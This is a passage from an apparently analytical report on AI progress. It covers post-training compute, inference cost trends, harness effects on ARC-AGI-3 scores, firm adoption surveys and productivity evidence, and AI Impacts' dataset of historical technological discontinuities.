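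Ord also estimates that increasing reinforcement learning improves results less than increasing thinking time by the same factor. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more thinking raised the score on a maths competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At around 30 points for each hundredfold increase, reinforcement learning would need two such increases, or 10,000 times more compute, to match the 60-point gain from thinking.

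Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Developers have probably also found better reinforcement learning methods since then, which can make the slope steeper.

The same article argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, overall, the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

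Both claims can be true, because users who want the best available performance keep paying for long outputs, while those content with last year's performance pay much less. Epoch AI also cautions that the savings may be smaller outside benchmarks, because cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar work. A complement may therefore arrive a year or more before most users can afford it, which delays the gains.

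### Estimates in 2026

Epoch AI's 2026 review still relied on the 2023 survey and the study by Ho and Berg for its estimates of post-training. The only yearly rate it added was Anthropic's figure of threefold a year, which the company called informal and did not explain. Developers publish too little about the compute they use in post-training for outsiders to calculate a trend. The review includes a guess that all improvements in training methods and data, including post-training, cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold.

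Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organization SaferAI, had a similar problem when they tried to turn the 2023 survey into a forecast. They concluded that the existing data was insufficient and that researchers needed new experiments, particularly on how well different enhancements combine.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, questions whether compute is the right unit. It lists learning from human feedback, reasoning and tools among changes that "are not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This objection is strongest for following instructions. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so more of it may never produce a helpful assistant. If so, an estimate that GPT-3 would have needed 3,900 times more compute describes a model nobody could build. The objection is weaker for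 science and maths questions, where larger pretrained models do score higher.

### How much depends on the pretrained model

A large gain from post-training does not make the pretrained model less important. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the two stages interact by training small models to play chess. Chess let them control all the training data and check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

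Models with better pretraining started reinforcement learning at a higher level and improved faster during it. The researchers could predict a model's score after a given amount of reinforcement learning from how well it had predicted human moves. They found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Better pretraining can make reinforcement learning more valuable, which resembles the mutual dependence that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described between a core technology and its complements. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at larger ones. At small budgets, the model had learned too little chess to benefit from reinforcement learning. Once it had learned more, further pretraining helped less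 than reinforcement learning did.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds a limit to this pattern. Its experiments varied how many fairly hard problems were in a model's pretraining data, then tested the model on harder ones that required 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning helped most when hard problems made up a modest part of the pretraining data, raising the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts by more than 22 percentage points. It added little when pretraining had covered much of the material. The chess models rarely solved the hardest puzzles, so they may not have reached the point where reinforcement learning adds little.

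The chess experiments also offer evidence on whether post-training draws out existing abilities or teaches new ones. If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among moves it already considers, the model should succeed more often on its first attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts should change much less. Shen and colleagues observed roughly this pattern in all but the smallest models.

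However, the effect differed between easy and hard puzzles, which the averages did not show. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. So even in this small, controlled setting, part of the gain seems to come from earlier pretraining and part from new learning.

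### The same model in different software

Changes to the software around a model leave no such doubt, because the weights stay the same. The clearest recent example is a pair of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player must work out the rules and the goal by playing, without instructions. The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

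ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses, the programs that pass each game to the model and return its moves. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
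|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses the earlier part of a conversation that grows too long, a step called compaction. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

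OpenAI had seen the same effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while its output fell to about a sixth.

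These gains came without any change to the model, and they made it cheaper to run, which longer thinking does not. They fit the definition of a harvest jump better than anything else in this section. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its own products already provide that reasoning. The Standard harness removes it, so the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent partly measures how much worse Astra performs in an unfamiliar setting. ChatGPT customers would not have seen a 37-point improvement when ARC Prize switched harnesses.

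ARC Prize gives every developer's model the same simple Standard harness to compare them fairly, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use the model. Mixing the two sets of results is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, and the change of harness added the other 37.

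The 55 points don't isolate the effect of post-training either. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and has not published results that separate their effects.

### How soon the complements arrived

The table below gives the month of publication or release for some pretrained models and for the complements that later improved them. Outsiders often do not know which pretrained model a newer product uses, so the last column shows whether the developer has confirmed it.

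| Pretrained base | Complement or improved model | Lag | Has the developer confirmed the base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Verifier for maths answers, October 2021 | 17 months | Yes |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | WebGPT, which uses a web browser, December 2021 | 19 months | Yes |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | 20 months | Yes; researchers also tested it on other models |
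| GPT-3, May 2020 | Instruction tuning with human feedback, March 2022 | 22 months | Yes |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 4 months | No; Epoch AI considers it likely |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 months | No; SemiAnalysis claims it |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 4 months | Partly; Anthropic called it an upgraded version |
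| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 1 month | Yes |

Chain-of-thought prompting is a complement that required no new equipment or training. Anyone with access to GPT-3 in 2020 could have asked it to reason through a problem, yet the paper that made the method famous appeared 20 months later. Most of that delay was the time people took to discover what the model could already do.

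The lags seem to have shortened greatly since then, but the recent ones are hard to interpret because a company may work on a pretrained model and its successor at the same time and announce them separately. If OpenAI did this, the four months between GPT-4o and o1-preview reflect when it chose to release them and are only weak evidence of how long the research took.

According to Ho and Berg, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from an early version of R1, which it had built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. A version of the complement therefore existed before the base it supposedly improved, so the one-month lag between V3 and R1 is not a useful measure of delay. Training on those outputs also means that V3 was not a purely pretrained model when R1 arrived.

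GPT-3's complements had to be invented, whereas developers now apply known post-training methods before they release a model, so customers may never see the version without them. This would shorten the visible lag even if new kinds of complement still took years to invent. The dates also show only when a complement arrived, not how long customers then take to get most of its value.

### Why post-training is no longer cheap

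The 2023 survey described complements that usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. According to Epoch AI, developers of most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training until late 2024. Reasoning training then allowed them to use much more compute for post-training. For a while, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less.

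Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough figures for GPT-4.5. OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining the model and $2 million on post-training. With the newer methods, it could have matched the model's overall performance by spending the same $2 million on post-training and only $20 million on pretraining. This explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute.

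OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and resources. Reinforcement learning takes longer on a larger model and needs many trial runs, and designing suitable tasks for the model to practise on also takes time. Competitors were also gaining ground, particularly in coding, so OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

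Post-training can improve a model with relatively little compute only for a short time, because its share of training compute soon grows. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, if pretraining compute stayed the same.

| Time | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
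|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 months | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 months | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 months | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute raises total training compute by only 9 percent, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore judged in September 2025 that post-training compute could not keep growing this fast for much more than a year. It expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

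Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model. The source is a marketing firm's blog, and a specialized coding model may not be typical. But in the chess experiments, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning also grew with the budget.

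Even these figures leave out the failed experiments and trial runs before a model's final training. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending as they prepared to go public. If a method took hundreds of trial runs to develop, the cost of applying it once doesn't reflect the full cost of the gain. The 2023 survey's figure of under 1 percent is closer to what an imitator would pay than to what the inventor spent.

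## Firm surveys and field data: when AI produces value in use

Developers can now post-train a model within months, but the gains described so far are mostly on tests. A firm that buys a capable model may face a second lag of years before it sees most of the gains in output or profit, as factories did after they bought motors. The evidence comes from government surveys, executives' answers and records of programmers' work, mostly from 2025 and 2026. The most detailed study concerns factories that adopted older kinds of AI.

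### Losses before gains in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a J-curve inside firms. It uses Census Bureau records to study technologies such as machine vision and software for predicting equipment failures. One dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and follows their growth to 2021. The other covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, when about 23 percent of American plants used AI.

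The researchers scored each firm's use of AI and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores vary. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher had about 2 percent lower value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases) by 2017, after allowing for changes in staff and equipment. These figures compare each firm with itself, but a firm might still have bought AI because it was already in trouble. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its use of AI, which makes that explanation look less likely.

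Firms that used more AI in 2017 then grew faster. Over the next four years, an AI-use score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8 percent more growth in employment, 0.5 percent more in revenue and 0.3 percent more in sales per worker. The gain in sales per worker is less than a fifth of the earlier 2 percent loss. This comparison is rough because the two measures differ, but the average adopter seems to have been recovering in 2021 and still well short of a net gain. The study could not determine when adopters broke even. It also followed only firms that survived, and the researchers think the later gains are probably somewhat overstated.

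Results depended heavily on a firm's age. The table, calculated from the paper's equations, shows the differences associated with an AI score one standard deviation higher.

| Age of firm | Value added, 2012–2017 | Growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years (about average) | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

According to these equations, firms younger than about 13 years had no early loss. The paper reports a gain of roughly 2 percent in labour productivity for younger businesses, but that appears to be the equation's estimate for a one-year-old firm. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less than others.

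Older plants that adopted AI gave up established management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' productivity loss to the loss of these practices. AI seems to have displaced a complement that was still useful, whereas old factory buildings got in the way of electric drive.

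The paper's most striking estimate, a 44 percent fall in total factor productivity, needs careful interpretation. A simple comparison of plants in 2021 gives a loss of only 1.3 percent. To get closer to the causal effect, the researchers looked for a factor that would change a plant's AI use without otherwise affecting its productivity, and chose whether its manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers had not named it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their output per worker was about 6 percent lower. The method attributes the whole 6 percent to that small difference in AI use. An increase of one full standard deviation in AI use therefore corresponds to a change in output per worker of −0.064 / 0.083 = −0.77 on a logarithmic scale, or a fall of 54 percent. The same method gives a fall of 44 percent for total factor productivity.

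Any other cause of the 6 percent gap would be magnified in the same way. For example, managers of ambitious, productive plants may have been more likely to notice that they lacked AI experts. The researchers checked two groups of plants in which expertise made no difference to AI use and found no clear productivity gap there, which is somewhat reassuring. They also say the 44 percent applies to plants whose decision to use AI depended on expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. The 2 percent loss is a better guide for a typical firm.

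With the same method, they found that plants using more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. They conclude that the losses came from disruption, not just uncounted investment. The dip here is therefore largely a real fall in production, unlike the dip in the original J-curve paper, which Brynjolfsson also co-wrote.

The length of the delay may differ for language models. The data end in 2022, before firms had much chance to use ChatGPT. A factory has to connect machine vision to its equipment and adjust the production line around it, while an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser.

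### How many firms use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025, the question was about AI used "in producing goods or services". The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which brought in more office work. In October 2026 the wording changed again, after an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

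| Wording of the question | Date | All firms using AI | Firms with 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | Mid-2025 | About 9% (June) | About 12% (September) |
| Any business function | Early May 2026 | 19.8% | 37% |
| Any business function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% | 40.7% (average of six surveys) |
| Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 19 October–1 November 2026 | 24.2% | n/a |

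The June 2025 figure comes from a Federal Reserve note (2026), and the figures for large firms in September 2025 and October 2026 come from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). According to TechInformed, the first change of wording almost doubled reported use between one survey and the next, so most of the apparent jump from 9 to 20 percent comes from the question. On comparable figures, reported use rose from about 17 percent in December 2025 to 24.6 percent in October 2026, which is still fast.

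The second change had less effect on the share of firms answering yes, but the share that did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

A firm counts as an AI user even if it uses AI very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a longer version of the Census survey from November 2025 to January 2026, found that 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Firms using AI made up 18 percent of all firms but employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use it.

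AI use is far higher in other surveys. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its American training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for a business course are hardly typical, but that does not easily explain the gap between use and integration within the same group.

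### More use, but little change in reported profits

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), published that August. Of those at organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organization was scaling up AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. Although 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37 percent attributed any earnings before interest and taxes, a standard measure of profit, to AI, about the same as in 2025.

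A lag between use and profit would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. The survey measured only whether AI had any effect on profit, so the 37 percent figure could stay flat even if the firms behind it earned much more from AI. Respondents may also overrate their own productivity. Competition could lead firms to pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices, so that AI creates value that never appears as profit. Running costs also matter, since about a fifth of respondents said these costs had limited their organization's use of AI.

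Executives have also predicted faster change than has occurred. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had.

### More code, but few more releases

Software is a good place to look for a second lag because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub records with data on each developer's AI use, and compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not.

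Three generations of AI coding tools each increased the number of commits, which are saved changes to a program. Autocomplete raised commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the cumulative increase to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. For later stages of development, MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the study reports 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. IT Brew reports that the agents that work alongside a programmer led to 741 percent more lines of code, 65 percent more pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) and 20 percent more releases.

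In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in the number of new apps and no rise in total use. New apps can take time to find users, and people have limited time to spend on their phones, so total use could stay flat even if the new apps are valuable. Still, the result suggests that counts of code, or even of apps, overstate what customers have gained so far.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions.

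A simplified model shows how strong a limit 0.25 is. Let C be coding, H the human work around it, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for output is

output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding and human work both start at 1, output is 1. If coding rises by 180 percent, to 2.8, while human work stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise it to only 1.26. This example assumes equal weights, but the 24 percent increase in output is close to the 30 percent increase in releases that the researchers observed.

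On this account, a better coding model would add little until firms changed how they review, test and plan software, just as a factory would gain little from a faster motor on one machine if the rest of the line stayed the same. But AI may also learn to do the reviewing and testing. Part of the needed change would then be technical, and AI developers could supply it in the next model.

Productivity gains from AI also seem to depend on experience. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* of roughly 160,000 GitHub developers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. The study's estimates of AI use run to the end of 2024, before most of the agents in the Demirer study, so later tools may have changed the pattern.

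### The dispute over national productivity

In 2026 economists disagreed about whether American productivity statistics had begun to show gains from AI. Some, including Brynjolfsson, thought firms were starting to benefit from their earlier investments. Others attributed the measured gains to the business cycle, the investment boom or revisions to the data.

Measured output per hour can rise for any of the other reasons even if no one is making good use of AI. If statisticians find they overcounted hours worked by 1 percent, measured productivity rises by about 1 percent although no firm has changed. When sales recover after a weak period, firms get more output from their existing staff. An investment boom can also raise labour productivity, as it did in the late 1990s, so that period is an awkward precedent for the harvest view.

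Executives' reports do not suggest a large gain before 2026. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. If the other 11 percent of firms produced 11 percent of output, they would have needed average gains of about 9 percent to raise overall productivity by 1 percent. They would have needed smaller gains if they were mainly large firms. Executives may also miss small improvements, and most answered before agents had spread widely.

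The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. American executives expected 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percentage points a year, which is close to the size of the computer-era revival. A gain of that size would matter a great deal if it lasted, but in one or two years of data it is easy to confuse with a cyclical recovery.

The J-curve model leaves the matter open because its implications depend on whether firms are reorganizing as they buy AI. In the model, official figures overstate growth only after investment in new skills and procedures has levelled off, yet 60 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected their organizations to increase AI investment in the following year. If spending on reorganization is rising too, official figures should still understate growth, and any measured acceleration would be more impressive than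 it looks. If firms are mostly buying AI without reorganizing, they have built up little hidden capital that could produce later gains.

Comparing industries would be a better test of whether AI is speeding up productivity growth than looking at the national total. If it is, productivity should rise most in the industries where firms use AI most. In early May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from that of other investment, because the information and finance sectors also spend heavily on computers.

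### Better models or better-organized firms?

Even a clear gain at a firm that uses AI could come from a better model, reorganized work or the two together. Suppose a firm's output would be as follows.

| | Old way of working | Redesigned work |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 102 |
| Newer model | 105 | 130 |

A survey of the firm before and after both the newer model and the redesign shows a gain of 30. The model adds 5 if it comes before the redesign and 28 if it comes after. Most of the gain depends on having both, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

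It is hard to tell whether a firm's gains come from redesigning its work or from better models, because the model rarely stays the same for long. OpenAI alone released new model families in April, July and September 2026, so a firm that spent that year redesigning its work would have changed models several times. The three generations of coding tools also combined better models with better surrounding software, and the published effects do not separate the two.

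McKinsey's survey offers some evidence that reorganizing work helps firms gain from AI. It classed 92 respondents as "high performers" because they credited AI with at least 5 percent of earnings and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organization had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429. By these figures, about one in six organizations that had redesigned their work were high performers, compared with about one in fifty of the rest. So most redesigns had not, or not yet, led to large reported profits. Well-run firms may also be better at both redesigning work and making money, and McKinsey sells advice on how to reorganize.

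The evidence that better models produce more value in use is also weak. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, compared 19 kinds of business department. Where GPT-5.6 improved more on a benchmark of work tasks, the share of requests going to OpenAI's most capable models tended to grow faster. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in improvement accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The share of requests also doesn't measure value, because a department can send more of its requests to the most capable models without producing anything more valuable.

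An experiment could separate the effects of better models and redesigned work more reliably than surveys can. A large company could give every team the same model, keep it fixed for a year and redesign the work of some teams chosen at random. It could then upgrade the model for half the teams in each group. Few companies would want to keep an outdated model for a year while their competitors upgraded.

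## Historical datasets: how discontinuities in technology were counted

Several researchers have gathered data on dozens of technologies to see how often progress jumps ahead of its past trend. The best-known collection of measured jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in April 2020. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), described jumps of more than ten years' progress as rare and counted about five verified examples, but the full investigation found many more.

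### How AI Impacts chose its trends

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed in a jump. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on the group's website and image searches for graphs with a sudden rise. As of December 2019, the group had not started or finished investigating about fifty of them. The published results cover 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives, book production and chess programs.

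Each area had many possible metrics. For a cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, a researcher could measure the pounds it cleans per minute in a laboratory, the pounds a worker cleans per day, or the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton. AI Impacts favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had clear data. It left out those that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and many suggestions for which it had found no relevant data.

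### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. For a trend that grows by a fixed amount each year, the calculation is

years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years elapsed

In the group's example, the previous record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new invention reaches 800 units. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They took five, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend.

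When a trend grows by a constant percentage each year, the calculation uses logarithms. A doubling equals about 70 years of progress in a field that grows by 1 percent a year, but about 7 years in one that grows by 10 percent. An improvement that would be a large jump in a slow field can therefore be too small to count as a discontinuity in a fast one.

The result also depends on how the researchers described past progress. They treated most trends as linear or exponential and calculated the average rate from the first and last points of a chosen period. If progress sped up, they generally started a new trend at the third point of the faster growth.

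The choice of curve can greatly change how far ahead of its time a technology appears. The *SS Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the nineteenth century, was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy ships that AI Impacts used for comparison had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper as it approaches a particular date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

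AI Impacts called a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". Many of these jumps came in short, sparse or erratic data, where almost any new point might fall off the trend line. So a researcher judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and the group called those that did "robust".

### What AI Impacts found

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more across the 38 trends. Of these, 39 exceeded a hundred years, and 14 of the 39 were robust. One event can cause discontinuities in several trends, so the 88 came from 63 events, and the 14 large, robust discontinuities came from ten. Twelve trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity.

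| Event | Metric | Approximate years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *SS Great Eastern* | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
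| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

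Some of these jumps brought little practical benefit at first. Grace's summary of the project, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), notes that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Its shells carried a small payload, and it was only accurate enough to hit a city.

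AI Impacts counts the first transatlantic telegraph cable as a jump of more than two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, because it measured the time needed to send 140 characters. The cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. If AI Impacts had measured the time needed to send a long letter, it might have found no jump.

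AI Impacts warns that it chose trends because they looked discontinuous, so its figure of 32 percent is at best a loose upper bound on how common large, robust jumps are in similar trends. The bound applies only to things people have measured. The suggested trends that the group dropped for lack of data may have been smoother or more uneven than the rest. It also studied some trends over short periods, so it may have missed jumps at other times.

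Even in this sample, large, robust jumps accounted for an average of only 14 percent of each trend's total progress. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, but still not very common. She expected further checking to produce many small corrections, but would have been surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of the 15, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Many of the jumps in the dataset may therefore be the start of a change in rate. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking.

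Growth can also speed up without a clear jump. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. AI Impacts measured a discontinuity around then, but it had only one data point for every fifty or hundred years, and the jump was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

### Features, performance and value

AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by how closely they tracked what people wanted from a technology. A "feature" is a desirable quality that covers much less than the technology's whole purpose, such as a ship's size. A "performance proxy" roughly measures how well the technology does its job, such as the cotton cleaned per person per day. A "value proxy" roughly measures what the activity is worth once its costs are included, such as the real price of books or the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

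The group separately classified metrics as "product" metrics, which concern goods and services that people use, or "technical" metrics, which concern basic physical quantities such as the brightness of a light. The table combines the two classifications.

| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities of 10 years or more | Average per trend | Discontinuities of 100 years or more | Average per trend |
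|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.0 |
| All other types | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.5 |

Product features had about fourteen times as many discontinuities per trend as product performance proxies, plausibly because an engineer can greatly increase a single feature by sacrificing others, as the designers of the Paris Gun did. It is much harder to simultaneously improve everything a buyer cares about.

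The difference is less certain than it looks in the table, because the trends overlap. Four of them are slightly different measures of tall structures. Each had between five and eight discontinuities, many from the same buildings, so together they account for at least 20 of the 88. Features are also easier to measure, and Grace points out that this could make researchers more likely both to study them and to find discontinuities in them.

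Only three of the 38 trends were value proxies, and none of the three had a discontinuity. This is weak evidence that value grows smoothly. Of all 38 trends, 53 percent had at least one discontinuity. If value proxies were just as likely to have one, the chance of finding none in three would still be about one in ten. Grace adds that these three were particularly hard to measure, so jumps in them were easier to miss.

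Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference between improving a feature and improving value. Their energy per unit of weight was about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. Its cost data were poor, however.

Penicillin is closer to the delayed gains discussed so far, because much of its advantage was that it was easier to use. It did not cause a discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and a tentative review suggested that it was not much more effective than the previous drug for patients who completed treatment. But it was far less unpleasant, so more people were likely to accept treatment. The researchers thought the gain might appear in a measure that included patients' suffering, but they found no readily available data for one. Their rough look suggested that treatment was already improving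 so fast that penicillin did not clearly stand out.

### Chess and image recognition

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, calculated from wins and losses. Grace found this trend so smooth that a 2008 rating four years ahead of it stood out.

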